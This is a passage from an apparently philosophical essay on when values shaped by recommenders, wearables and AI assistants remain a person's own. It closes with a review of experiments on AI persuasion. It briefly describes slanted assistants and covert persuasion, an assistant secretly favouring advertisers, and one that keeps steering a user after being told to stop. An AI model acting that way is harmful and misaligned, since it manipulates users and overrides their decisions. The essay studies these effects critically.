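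A person can also notice that her values have changed without noticing what changed them. A doctor who has used a diagnostic system for three years may know that she now puts efficiency ahead of talking to patients, and believe that experience taught her this. She meets the condition because she is aware of the shift and can compare it with her other commitments. But if the system's recommendations taught her to favour efficiency, she lacks a fact that might change her verdict. Christman's revised test includes that fact because it requires an adequate history. The evidence that Buijsman and colleagues cite, on people who fail to notice that an AI system is biased, mainly concerns unnoticed causes, so it doesn't by itself show that people can't notice their own values shifting.

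### Could she have changed course?

Ammann calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of the procedure that put it in office, whether or not its policies are good. With this test, she doesn't have to judge the new value by standards that may have changed along with it.

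She proposes that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can still slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this with three people who end up loving jazz.

A friend who loves jazz takes Daniel to a concert, where Daniel falls asleep. But he suspects that the music has a value he can't yet hear, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. This is hard at first, and he could give up at any point, but he gradually comes to appreciate jazz as deeply as his friend does.

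Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses psychoactive drugs and elaborate techniques of coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. She may have chosen to attend the first few meetings, but the methods are designed to exploit her psychology, and she soon has little say in what happens to her.

Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, regularly going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley did not set out to discover anything, the company shaped its recommendations more to serve its economic interests than to broaden Finley's horizons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But Finley experienced nothing like the cult's coercion.

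Ammann takes the case no further, but someone judging it can consider its stages separately. Finley hardly directed the first weeks, when the videos kept coming. Once Finley began choosing books and buying concert tickets, the recommender no longer controlled what they heard, and they had many chances to lose interest. The company's motive matters only indirectly, since a record shop also wants to make money from its customers' taste. The motive would have weakened Finley's control if it led the company to make jazz videos hard to avoid, but it would have made little difference if Finley could have stopped them with one tap.

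One reader of Ammann's proposal objected that some acceptable changes can't be stopped midway, and compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping would be dangerous. For example, someone might sign up for a programme that locks her out of every social network for three months and can't be cancelled. By week five she is miserable and would quit if she could. By the end she values long, uninterrupted evenings and is grateful for the lock. She couldn't slow, stop or redirect the change, but it would be strange to call her new value alien.

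Ammann takes this point seriously and accepts that people are sometimes better off committing themselves in advance. The reader suggested judging such changes by whether the person would endorse them both now and when better informed. Ammann hesitates because nobody knows what this better-informed self would accept, or whether there is only one such self. She would rather miss some good changes than give up the safeguard, and says she would refuse to press a button that made everyone oppose war unless people could somehow back out.

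On a middle view, a period without an exit seems compatible with authenticity if the person knowingly agreed to it and regains control at the end. Mele's exception for bypassing that a person arranges herself covers the woman who locked her accounts, since she knew what she was entering. His example of the addict shows that choosing to start isn't enough. But when the lock opens after three months, the woman can review her new taste for quiet evenings and abandon it if she wants to, whereas the addict can't abandon hers. Hardly anyone who installs a news app has agreed to such a period.

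*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper with the same argument as Ammann's, adds that AI systems should not obstruct legitimate changes either. If an assistant had learned Daniel's tastes in the week of the concert and filtered out jazz from then on, it would have kept him from acquiring a value of his own.

### Working towards a value one does not yet hold

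Some theories of rational choice have trouble explaining why Daniel listens to music that bores him for the sake of a value he doesn't have. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls this kind of effort aspiration and the reasons behind it proleptic. A proleptic reason has two parts. One motivates the person as he is now, and for Daniel it might be the wish to understand what his friend hears. The other is the value of the music itself, which he will see fully only if he succeeds.

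Callard is answering a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from those she already has, she has only worked out their consequences. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or from outside. Either way, she has not given herself a new value. The investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school, an example Callard takes from Jean Hampton, fits the first case. He had wanted to be a clown since his teens and had to overcome other people's expectations, but he had little to learn about what he wanted.

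She solves this by denying that the earlier self has to set the standard. Aspirants measure their efforts against the people they are trying to become, whom they understand imperfectly at first and better as they go on. When Daniel replays a solo because he suspects he missed something, he is judging his listening by that of someone who already loves jazz. His present desires cause what he does, so this requires no backward causation, even though the standard he is trying to meet is that of his future self.

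If this is right, a judge shouldn't expect Daniel's old values to have supported the new one in any detail. Asking him halfway through whether he endorses his interest in jazz won't help much either. Callard says that an aspirant neither identifies with the outlook she is acquiring nor feels alienated from it. She is in conflict between two ways of seeing, so an honest answer would sound confused. The work itself is better evidence. It shows in her struggle to keep up an interest, her repeated attempts to get something right, and her wish to be further along.

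Aspirants rely heavily on teachers, mentors and friends. For Callard, these helpers must assist the person's own activity, not replace it. A recommender could help Daniel as a teacher would, by putting recordings in a sensible order, since he would still have to do the listening. A system that maximises immediate clicks would fail him in a different way, by dropping the jazz once he got bored in the first week, just when he needed to persist.

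Aspiration is a good sign that a value is someone's own, but it is neither a requirement nor a guarantee. Many people come to love a city or a sport without trying to, and Finley may be one of them. A novice in Elsa's cult may sincerely struggle to hear what the older members claim to hear, and long to be more like them, while the cult decides what she reads, when she sleeps and whom she meets.

### Outside causes and unchosen upbringings

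All these tests distinguish some histories from others, but a sceptic may doubt that the difference is real, because everything about a person ultimately has causes beyond her control. Garnett (2015) describes the challenge philosophers pose to those who believe that people can be free even if every event has a prior cause: if people can be free when natural forces control them, it is hard to see why it should matter who or what is in control.

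How a value was formed can matter because causes reach a person's values by different routes. When the mother of the would-be oncologist asked how he would feel about breaking bad news, she gave him something to think about, and he could have decided that he would cope. The dean's brainwashers also influenced Beth from outside, but they did not work through her judgement. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, points out that without the influence of our culture, families and friends, we might not have had any values.

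It is often unclear whether an influence works through someone's judgement or bypasses it. A student who shares a flat with a jazz lover may pick up a taste for jazz by hearing it through the wall, without weighing anything. If that is bypassing, it is often harmless, which is presumably why Mele's test also requires that the person be unable to shed the resulting value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the line between ordinary influences and those that undermine autonomy extremely elusive, and no version of the test has drawn it sharply.

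Upbringing poses a harder problem. A four-year-old can't attend to the development of her values, let alone reflect on it rationally, and her parents shape those values long before she can redirect them. If a value were authentic only when the person had directed its formation, nobody's earliest values would be authentic, nor would anything built on them. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020) distinguishes positive historical conditions, which require that a person's values came about in a certain way, from negative ones, which require only that they did not come about in certain bad ways. Mele's condition is negative, so a child raised in the ordinary way can meet it without having directed how her values formed. She also has few capacities for control that her parents could bypass. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* suggests pairing Mele's requirement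 for developed agents with a theory for toddlers that ignores history.

A negative condition should still rule out some upbringings. Graff's example of a wife whose parents raised her to put her husband first is difficult if she is content and reasons well. We could ask whether she was ever able to consider another life, and whether she could do so now. If her upbringing kept her from considering one, it inhibited reflection in Christman's sense. If she seriously considered other lives as an adult and kept her values, it matters much less that they came from her parents. Teenagers on a social network fall between these cases. At fourteen they have some ability to assess what they care about, so a feed can bypass that ability, but they have few settled values against which to notice a change.

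### What a judge would need to know

The versions of the formation test require different evidence.

| Version | Facts to establish |
|---|---|
| Christman's original test | What she valued before the change, how much of it she noticed, and whether pressure or exhaustion kept her from reflecting |
| Mele's test | Whether the change bypassed her judgement, whether she arranged it, what earlier values support the result, and whether she can shed it |
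| Christman's revised test | An accurate history of the value, her reaction to it on several occasions, and anything that might distort that reaction |
| Awareness condition (Buijsman and colleagues) | How her values before and after compare, and whether she could have noticed the difference |
| Ammann's legitimacy | Who started each stage, what ways she had to slow, stop or redirect it, and whether they worked when she tried them |
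| Callard's aspiration | Signs of effort towards the value, and whether others helped with that effort or took it over |

The user can find some of these facts herself. Diaries, messages and old work can show what she used to value, and friends may remember a change that she has forgotten. Only the company knows what it showed her, what it held back and which version of the product she was using. No record can show directly what she would have resisted if she had been paying attention, so a judge has to infer it from how she behaved in comparable situations. If the documentary maker once turned down a broadcaster who wanted her to cut a film by half, that is some evidence that she would have resisted the platform too if she had seen what was happening.

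Most people couldn't document the origins of their values, so it matters who has the burden of proof. Quante proposes that we presume people to be autonomous and look more closely only when someone gives a good reason for doubt. He thinks philosophers should stop searching for a complete list of conditions for autonomy and instead identify particular circumstances that defeat the presumption. On this approach, Daniel doesn't have to produce notes on his weeks of listening, and a recommender's involvement alone isn't a reason to investigate Finley. There would be a reason if the app had kept showing Finley the videos after being asked to stop.

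## Whether unequal power by itself makes a value inauthentic

Finley never tried to stop the jazz videos. If Finley had tried and the company had ignored the request, Finley could have done little about it. Someone might think this imbalance by itself makes Finley's love of jazz inauthentic, no matter how it developed or how gladly Finley now endorses it. Someone else might reply that the endorsement and formation tests cover everything that matters, so the company's power makes no further difference to whether the love of jazz is authentic.

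The claim about goal-shaping systems mentions unequal power without specifying what it contributes. There are three possibilities:

1. Unequal power is enough to make a value inauthentic. For this to be true, freedom from such power must be part of what makes a value someone's own. A single authentic value formed under a much stronger party would refute it.
2. Unequal power tends to spoil the conditions in which people form values. This allows for exceptions, but it needs a mechanism, and evidence that the mechanism often operates.
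3. Unequal power gives a user reason to distrust her own endorsement. This can be true even if the system has changed nothing, provided that the stronger party could have produced her endorsement and she can't easily tell whether it did.

### Accounts that make power part of autonomy

People can be content with lives that someone else controls, and feminist philosophers have long debated whether such people are autonomous. Many defend "relational" accounts, on which a person's autonomy depends partly on her relationships and social position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* separates causal accounts, on which relationships strengthen or damage the capacities that autonomy requires, from constitutive accounts, on which some relationships rule out autonomy by definition, however good the person's capacities are. Unequal power could rule out autonomy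 by itself only if a constitutive account is right.

Marina Oshana argues that autonomy is a condition of a person's life over time, in which the person has real power and authority over the matters important to that life. Her best-known example is a woman living under the Taliban who can't support herself, has no legal custody of her children and can't travel without a male relative's permission. Oshana says that even if this woman endorses her situation, her plan of life continues only because someone else wills it.

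In *The Social Dimension of Autonomy*, Kauppinen similarly concludes that Jim, a slave who grew up free, is not autonomous, although there is nothing wrong with his mind. Jim reasons well, respects himself and has worked out a plan for a good life. His master might tolerate the plan, but could also undo it on a whim.

The documentary maker's position is a much milder version of Jim's, since the platform could end her career by changing its ranking. According to this argument, her project isn't securely her own if it survives only as long as a stronger party leaves it alone.

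That is true of its security, but a value can be insecure without being inauthentic. Jim's plan is as much his own as anyone's. He made it himself, and the master can take away only his chance to live by it. Kauppinen accepts something close to this in a footnote on Spartacus, whose desire to rebel may have been autonomous even though, as a slave, he was not. Oshana's account also concerns persons, not their particular values. She says a newly freed prisoner who meets her other conditions is autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison. His wish is the same before and after his release, so it would be strange if being released made it his own.

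Treating power as enough to make a value inauthentic raises a further problem. The platform has as much power over the film-maker's old love of long, slow shots as over her new taste for clips. If that power alone made values inauthentic, both would be inauthentic, and she would have no value of her own to recover. Judging her case requires a test that can distinguish between the two.

Catriona Mackenzie suggests that autonomy has three dimensions, which would explain why philosophers disagree about people like Jim. Self-determination is having the opportunity to make and carry out important decisions, self-governance is having the skills and capacities to do so, and self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to do so. She places Oshana's account under self-determination and accounts based on critical reflection under self-governance. On this scheme, the platform's power directly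 limits the film-maker's self-determination. Whether her values are her own is mainly a question about self-governance, so her dependence on the platform doesn't answer it.

Natalie Stoljar's account looks at what people value. In one case from this debate, Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student with good grades and many friends who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Benson doubts that she would have resisted absorbing the fashion industry's standards even if she had noticed it happening, so she may pass Christman's original test.

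Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, counts Stoljar among the philosophers who think that people who live by such norms fail to be autonomous because the norms are false. He objects that these philosophers still have to explain why living by a false norm is a failure to govern oneself, and not just a mistake. In any case, power has no essential role in this approach. The norm would be equally false if the student had learned it from a younger cousin, and the approach doesn't apply to values like a step target or a love of jazz.

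### Deference that can answer for itself

On content-neutral accounts, any value can be a person's own if she has reflected on it in the right way, so someone can freely prefer a traditional or even a subordinate life. Marilyn Friedman applies this to a woman who stays in an abusive marriage out of religious conviction. If that conviction is what the woman really cares about, her choice can be autonomous, though Friedman considers it less autonomous than that of someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

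Andrea Westlund compares how two fundamentalist women, who both accept a subordinate position, respond to criticism. One listens to objections and answers them, although they never persuade her, while the other isn't prepared to engage with them. Westlund considers only the first woman autonomous. Since both can be subject to the same power, power alone can't explain the difference.

Westlund, in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, adds that she was never strongly tempted by the idea that a "true" self must be in charge. When she speaks of owning a motive, she means being responsible or answerable for it. *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001) argues that extreme deference can destroy this kind of ownership. The philosopher Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife" buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and tends not to form interests of her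 own. If a friend asked her to defend the move, she would probably give her husband's reasons.

Answerability can be too easy a test of authenticity. Benson's student could defend her beauty treatments by the standards she has absorbed, and Shelley could defend her step target by citing her health. An objection from outside those standards is more revealing. If someone asks Shelley about the opera, she might explain why she gave it up, or she might find that she can answer only by citing her step count.

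Khader (2020) points out that feminist theorists have different intuitions about these examples. Some think that a woman who thinks carefully and concludes that wives should be submissive shows that traditional lives can be autonomous. Others think that any account which calls her autonomous must be wrong. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* also notes that Oshana and Westlund reached conflicting conclusions about the woman living under the Taliban. The argument that unequal power is enough to make a value inauthentic depends heavily on such judgements, so this disagreement weakens it.

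Critics also suspect that constitutive accounts invite paternalism. *Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries, 2025) defends Oshana and others against this charge. The charge may be unfair to Oshana, who assesses a person's circumstances and doesn't rule out any particular desire, but it would hold against the view that unequal power by itself makes values inauthentic. A regulator who held that view could dismiss what a heavy user of a platform said mattered to her without asking how she came to care about it.

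### Teachers, parents and doctors

Unequal power does not always make a value inauthentic. A piano teacher has a great deal of power over an eight-year-old pupil. She chooses the pieces, knows far more than he does and decides when he is ready for a concert. But if he comes to love Bach, nobody would call that love inauthentic because of her power.

Garnett's account of deference helps explain why relations like this can be harmless. Someone shows "practical deference" if she is disposed to treat another person's wanting something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever that person wants. The Deferential Wife invites certain guests because her husband wants them there, and would have invited others if he had wanted them instead. Similarly, a robber's victim has a strong reason to hand over his wallet, but would have the same reason to stand on one leg if the robber demanded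 it.

Following a doctor's advice is usually different, because the patient relies on the doctor's judgement and not on the doctor's will. Garnett imagines a patient whose doctor recommends medicine X and then leaves the room. From an email open on her screen, he learns that she has a grudge against him, hopes X will harm him, and judges Y best for his condition. If he trusts her expertise, he should take Y.

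Parents are a harder case, since a child who puts on her coat because her father said so may well be deferring to his will. But good parents and teachers want her to have less need to defer to them as she grows up. Nguyen suspects that the friend who introduced him to jazz would have been very disappointed if, ten years later, he had loved it in exactly the way she did.

We can adapt the story of the email to an AI assistant. Suppose a woman takes a job on an assistant's advice, then reads a leaked memo showing that the company had told the assistant to favour employers who advertise with it, and that the assistant would otherwise have recommended a different job. If she now wishes she had taken the other job, she was relying on the assistant's judgement, but if she thinks she should do whatever the company wants, she is deferring to the company's will. Most people would surely regret the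 choice. That attitude is healthy, but it does little to protect them if they never see the memo, and they may be less able than a doctor's patient to hold the adviser to account.

Even complete deference doesn't prove that a value is inauthentic. Garnett argues that people can identify with almost anything, so the Deferential Wife's wish to serve may belong to her deepest self. In his view, she lacks autonomy because her husband rules her, not because her values are foreign to her. A user who did whatever an app told her would have the same kind of serious problem, but it might not be the inauthenticity that the claim about goal-shaping systems describes.

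### Measures that people adopt willingly

John and Shelley didn't defer to anyone's wishes. They bought Fitbits to walk more, and the devices worked. Nguyen still treats their holiday as a case of value capture, which has three conditions. First, a person has rich or subtle values, or is still developing them. Second, she encounters an explicit version of some value in her surroundings, typically simplified, standardised or expressed as a number. Third, that version comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life, without her adapting it.

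His main evidence for value capture is Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's sociological study of law school rankings in the United States. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* published its ranking, applicants compared schools with different missions, such as corporate practice, research or service to a poor community, and had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants assumed that they should get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some had practical reasons, since employers also look at rankings, but a majority seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

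Capture can change how a person applies a value without openly replacing it. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this "application capture". This is a problem for endorsement tests, because she will sincerely endorse truth and understanding while the citation count determines what she writes. An investigator would have to ask how she decides whether an article has succeeded.

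Nguyen accepts that people often genuinely agree to value capture, and that it sometimes brings benefits that outweigh its drawback. The drawback is that a person adopts a measure she can't adapt to herself, however she acquired the value. He compares this to the licence agreement for a phone, which the customer can only accept or reject as a whole. Shelley may be able to choose a target of 8,000 steps instead of 10,000, but she can't make the device count an hour of dancing by how much she enjoyed it.

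Institutions have good reasons for making their measures rigid. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the area needed to support an average family, so it was smaller where the soil was rich, and determining its size took local knowledge. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official, but a family can learn little from it about whether it can live off the land. Step counts are like acres, because a company can collect and compare them from millions of people only if it leaves out what walking means to each person.

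When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first adopted the sport's standard difficulty scale as his goal, and it made him miserable. Because he noticed how he felt, he was able to change his goal. He began to look for elegant climbs and tried to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home happy and rested. Someone captured by the scale would have kept trying to climb harder routes.

This is a convincing account of how an outside measure can fit a person badly, but it doesn't show that the measure is inauthentic. Nguyen avoids the word "alienation" because captured people can be wholehearted and energetic. He reports that an earlier version of his paper explained the harm as a violation of autonomy, and that reading feminist work on relational autonomy led him to abandon this explanation. But he hasn't quite dropped the idea, since he says in another footnote that devices like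 the Fitbit significantly undermine their users' deliberation.

His examples also show that capture doesn't require a stronger party. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, stressed in a long accompanying report how much the ranking simplified. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on rising in the ranking, although the committee had hardly any power over them and they gained no concrete reward for it.

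In another case, which Nguyen has slightly fictionalised, he and his colleagues agreed to defend the humanities at their university by aiming for a 5% increase in posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to promote creativity, but nobody could think of a way to track it. Nguyen uses the term "value swamping" for cases where people help to set targets that then come to dominate their reasoning. Value swamping loses much of the same nuance as value capture, even though the people involved chose the targets together.

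Power affects how easily someone can change a measure that doesn't suit her. Nguyen's colleagues could reopen their discussion, while Shelley can't negotiate with Fitbit. But a rigid measure could have displaced Shelley's other values even if the company that sold it to her had gone bankrupt the next day.

### What wearables add

Owens and Cribb (2017), in *‘My Fitbit Thinks I Can Do Better!’*, examine the advertised promise that wearables give people more control over their health. They distinguish deciding from acting. Information and encouragement can help someone decide to exercise, but a device doesn't help a person who has no time, money or safe place to do it, and may only make her anxious about missed targets.

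Owens and Cribb also doubt that a device can help its user decide in the way a good human trainer can. A trainer has to encourage a client without taking over, which requires constant judgement. A device also reflects its maker's ideas about health. Smart watches display the message "Time to stand!", and an app called Forksy let friends monitor what a user ate and comment on her poor choices. Owens and Cribb compare such devices to a canteen manager who puts the fruit in front of the cake so that staff choose it more often. They don't think voluntary use settles whether a device supports its user's autonomy.

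Their most vivid example is the essayist David Sedaris. At first his Fitbit got him to walk 15,000 steps when he would have stopped at 12,000. Eventually he was walking 60,000, or about 25 miles. When the device died, he felt free, but then walking seemed pointless if nothing counted his steps. He held out for five hours before ordering a replacement. Sedaris is a humorist and may be exaggerating, so his story shows what such a change would look like but not how often it happens. If the story is accurate, though, he consented twice, and the second time he knew what the device did to him. His second consent is poor evidence that the standard of counted steps was his own, because he was already judging his walks by it.

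Owens and Cribb describe the makers of wearables as large and often unaccountable, but their conclusion doesn't depend on size alone. They think a wearable may disrupt a person's judgement especially when its built-in values differ from what she wants on reflection and it uses manipulative techniques. Their criticism would largely not apply to an equally powerful company whose product followed its users' considered wishes. Their argument therefore supports the view that unequal power tends to spoil how users form their values, since a user who can't change the product has to accept whatever values its maker built in.

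### Handing over self-government

The philosopher Mikhail Valdman has defended outsourcing self-government, which means letting someone else run one's life. Suppose a man lets an assistant choose his job, flat and holidays because it applies his values better than he does. He still has the same values and lives by them more successfully than before. People already hand their taxes to accountants without losing any authenticity. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* gives this idea some support by arguing that a person's authority over her own choices must be something she can share.

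Garnett's work suggests one objection. He allows that a person can autonomously choose a life of deference, but that choice doesn't make her later decisions her own, and her life is still "ghost-written". The objection is strong if the man does whatever the assistant's owner wants, but weaker if he relies on the assistant's judgement of what serves his values, as a patient relies on a good doctor.

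Nguyen's climbing example raises a different difficulty, because people find out which values suit them partly by living by them and noticing when they are bored or absorbed. If the man dislikes the job the assistant chose and concludes that he cares less about money than he thought, he is still revising his own values. But if he asks the assistant what his boredom means and accepts whatever it tells him, he is letting it determine his values as well as make his decisions.

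A man who shares authority over his decisions with an assistant also needs to be able to take it back. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* argues that sharing authority depends partly on other people recognising the person as an equal who is entitled to share it. A client who dismisses an accountant expects the accountant to stop. If the man tells the assistant to stop choosing for him and it keeps steering him towards certain jobs, he is no longer sharing his authority, because his decision to end the arrangement isn't respected.

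Someone who hands his decisions over to an assistant might never try to end the arrangement. *The Abnegated Self*, which discusses people who seem to transfer their agency to someone or something else, recalls a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost part of himself and couldn't know it. Most users of an assistant are far from this condition, but the example shows why a user's satisfaction with the arrangement can't prove that he has kept his values. Outsourcing decisions is compatible with authenticity if he still reviews his values himself, even when the other party is much more powerful. If he outsources that review too, his values may still be his own, but he has given up his main way of finding out.

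### Why a stronger party is still a reason for doubt

Power, then, is not what makes a value inauthentic. But it can make the damage more likely and harder for the user to detect.

Power can do damage by controlling which options people have. The philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster describes this as an unconscious adjustment that spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. The documentary maker may have lost her taste for long films in the same way. Diana Meyers adds that an oppressive upbringing can leave people good at everyday decisions but limit which large ones they consider, such as whether to have a career at all. A feed might do something similar to a user who chooses well among the videos it offers but never considers spending the evening differently.

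A stronger party can also weaken someone's trust in her own judgement. Benson describes an imaginative, excitable woman whose husband, a physician she trusts, treats her temperament as an illness. She comes to see herself as incompetent, and she doesn't resist because his reasons carry medical authority. She can still reason well, but she no longer relies on her reasoning. An assistant that seems to know everything could have the same effect on a user if it kept correcting how she interprets her own quarrels and moods.

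These mechanisms are plausible and support the view that unequal power tends to spoil the way people form values. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence about real users, and the answer may differ from one kind of system to another.

The case for distrusting one's own endorsement needs less evidence. Friedman says that people's reflections under coercion are less likely to reveal what they really care about, though they still can. Most goal-shaping systems don't coerce anyone, but a similar point holds wherever the stronger party can influence both a value and the user's opinion of it. Some made-up numbers can show how this works. Suppose a user would endorse 90% of the values that are her own and 30% of those that are not. If she starts out thinking that a certain value is equally likely to be hers or not, finding that she endorses it should raise her confidence that it is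 hers to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 75\%.$$

If a company can shape her opinions so well that she would also endorse 80% of inauthentic values, the same calculation gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, barely more than the 50% she started with. Her endorsement is now only weak evidence that the value is authentic, but she has gained no evidence that it is inauthentic. To conclude that it probably is, she would need to start with a lower probability that it is authentic, and only evidence that such systems often make values inauthentic could justify that.

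Users can also distrust their own values too much. Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod both argue that autonomy requires some trust in one's own competence, and McLeod adds that the trust has to be justified. Telling users to doubt everything they care about would undermine that trust, as the physician did to his wife. Reading the news on a phone doesn't by itself give a user reason to doubt her love for her children. She has reason to doubt a particular endorsement when a stronger party could have influenced it, had something to gain and left her no independent way of checking.

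By this standard, users of an ordinary step counter have little reason for distrust, because its maker has little power over them. The problem on John and Shelley's holiday was mostly that the measure was rigid. They would have more reason for distrust if an insurer set their premiums by their steps, because they would then have a financial motive to persuade themselves that the target was worthwhile.

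There is more reason to doubt that a recommender's user holds a value authentically when their income or friendships depend on the recommender. A documentary maker who earns a living through a platform has a motive to like what it rewards, and the company that runs the platform has a motive to keep versions of the recommender that have this effect on film-makers.

If a user discusses her new priorities only with an assistant, its agreement adds almost nothing to her own judgment, however sensible its reasons sound. Talking to her sister and an old colleague as well would give her evidence outside the company's control.

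## Gathering evidence about real users

To find out how often technologies make people's values inauthentic, we need evidence about many users. The simulated recommenders described earlier can't provide it, because researchers decided in advance how the simulated users would react. The evidence has to come from experiments with real people, records of how people use a product, and people's own accounts of how it affected them. Researchers have gathered all three, but they have mostly measured opinions, beliefs, actions or feelings, and hardly ever values.

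### Experiments on opinions

In *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and the others had a writing assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue its side, and in a survey straight afterwards their own opinions had moved towards it too. Most of them didn't notice that the assistant was slanted.

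The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so we know that the assistant caused the shift. Sharma and colleagues would class the effect on the posts as a distortion of action, since someone can publish a post that misstates what they think. The shift in the survey answers matters more for authenticity, as does the fact that so few people noticed the slant. Several formation tests depend on whether a person was aware of a change, or would have resisted it if she had been. To apply those tests, the researchers would have had to show participants how their opinions had changed and why, then ask whether they wanted to keep their new opinions.

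In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases*, published the same year, the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute asked volunteers to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue samples. Some volunteers received advice, supposedly from an AI system, that was consistently wrong about one kind of image. They tended to make the same mistake and kept making it after the researchers withdrew the advice, so a system's influence can outlast its use. But these volunteers still cared about the same things. They had learned a wrong way of reading images, which anyone could correct by telling them the right one.

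Both experiments are now old, and later ones have used far more capable chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how much people agreed with statements about British politics before and after they talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. If a value is a lasting standard, follow-ups like this are better evidence of a change in values than a survey on the day.

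Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament in a series of experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and practised for hours. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

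Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this advantage to how quickly AI systems produce large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If someone changes her mind because she has learned something true, she has used her own judgement, so her new view would pass most formation tests for authenticity. The case is less clear if she gives in because the claims arrive faster than she can check them.

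A chatbot seems to have much less effect when it hasn't been told to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people moved towards a model's side when the researchers had told it to argue for that side. When it discussed the topic without such instructions, they didn't detectably move, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would be of interest. This is some reassurance about accidental political influence, at least within a single conversation.

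Covert persuasion doesn't seem to work well either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third also had an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

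| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

This is reassuring about authenticity. Covert influence is more threatening than open persuasion, because a user can't guard against persuasion she doesn't recognise, and it had hardly any effect. Velez and colleagues add that chatbots can't force users into open persuasion, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. But an economic policy may not come up often in ordinary conversations, whereas someone unhappy in her marriage may discuss it with an assistant every evening, which gives a slant in its answers many more chances to influence her.

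Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, yet there is no evidence of them persuading people outside studies. This argument has some force for elections, where journalists and researchers are looking for such effects. But hardly anyone is watching for changes in what people care about, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that these systems aren't changing people's values.

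None of these experiments measured values. Suppose a chatbot talks a woman out of supporting a tariff by showing her that it would make food more expensive for poor families. She changes her opinion because she still cares about those families. Someone can also keep all her political opinions while coming to care much less about politics. So the 21-point shift doesn't show that chatbots change values. The 1-point shift is only weak evidence that they don't, because a technology can change values without any argument, as when John and Shelley's Fitbits led them to value opera less.

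### Judgements that change anyway

People's judgements also change when no system is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices each within about two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs.

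When people saw the same pair again, they changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. A study of a technology's influence therefore needs a comparison group. Suppose researchers ask people a hard moral question before and after two weeks with an assistant, and 18% change their answer. If 16% of people without the assistant also change theirs, only the difference of two percentage points is evidence that the assistant had an effect.

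The direction of the changes also matters. Tired or distracted people switch in both directions, whereas a slanted assistant would move more people one way than the other. This could happen even if the same share of people changed their answers in both groups.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people made their decisions. For each session, they fitted a statistical model to a person's 60 choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each consideration. The more time passed between two sessions, the less often the person's two models predicted the same choice of patient. The weight someone gives to different considerations over many choices is much closer to a value than her opinion of one policy is. Researchers could use the same method to find out whether an assistant changes what its users give weight to.

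Some participants took fewer considerations into account as the sessions went on. Nobody had given them a simplified measure, and they may just have been getting bored or finding a short cut. But if they had been using an app during that time, an investigator might have diagnosed value capture. Other people's answers seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think AI developers should respect changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they stress that you can't tell from choices alone how or why someone's preferences changed. Data on choices can show that a value has shifted, but a formation test also needs other evidence.

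### A million and a half conversations

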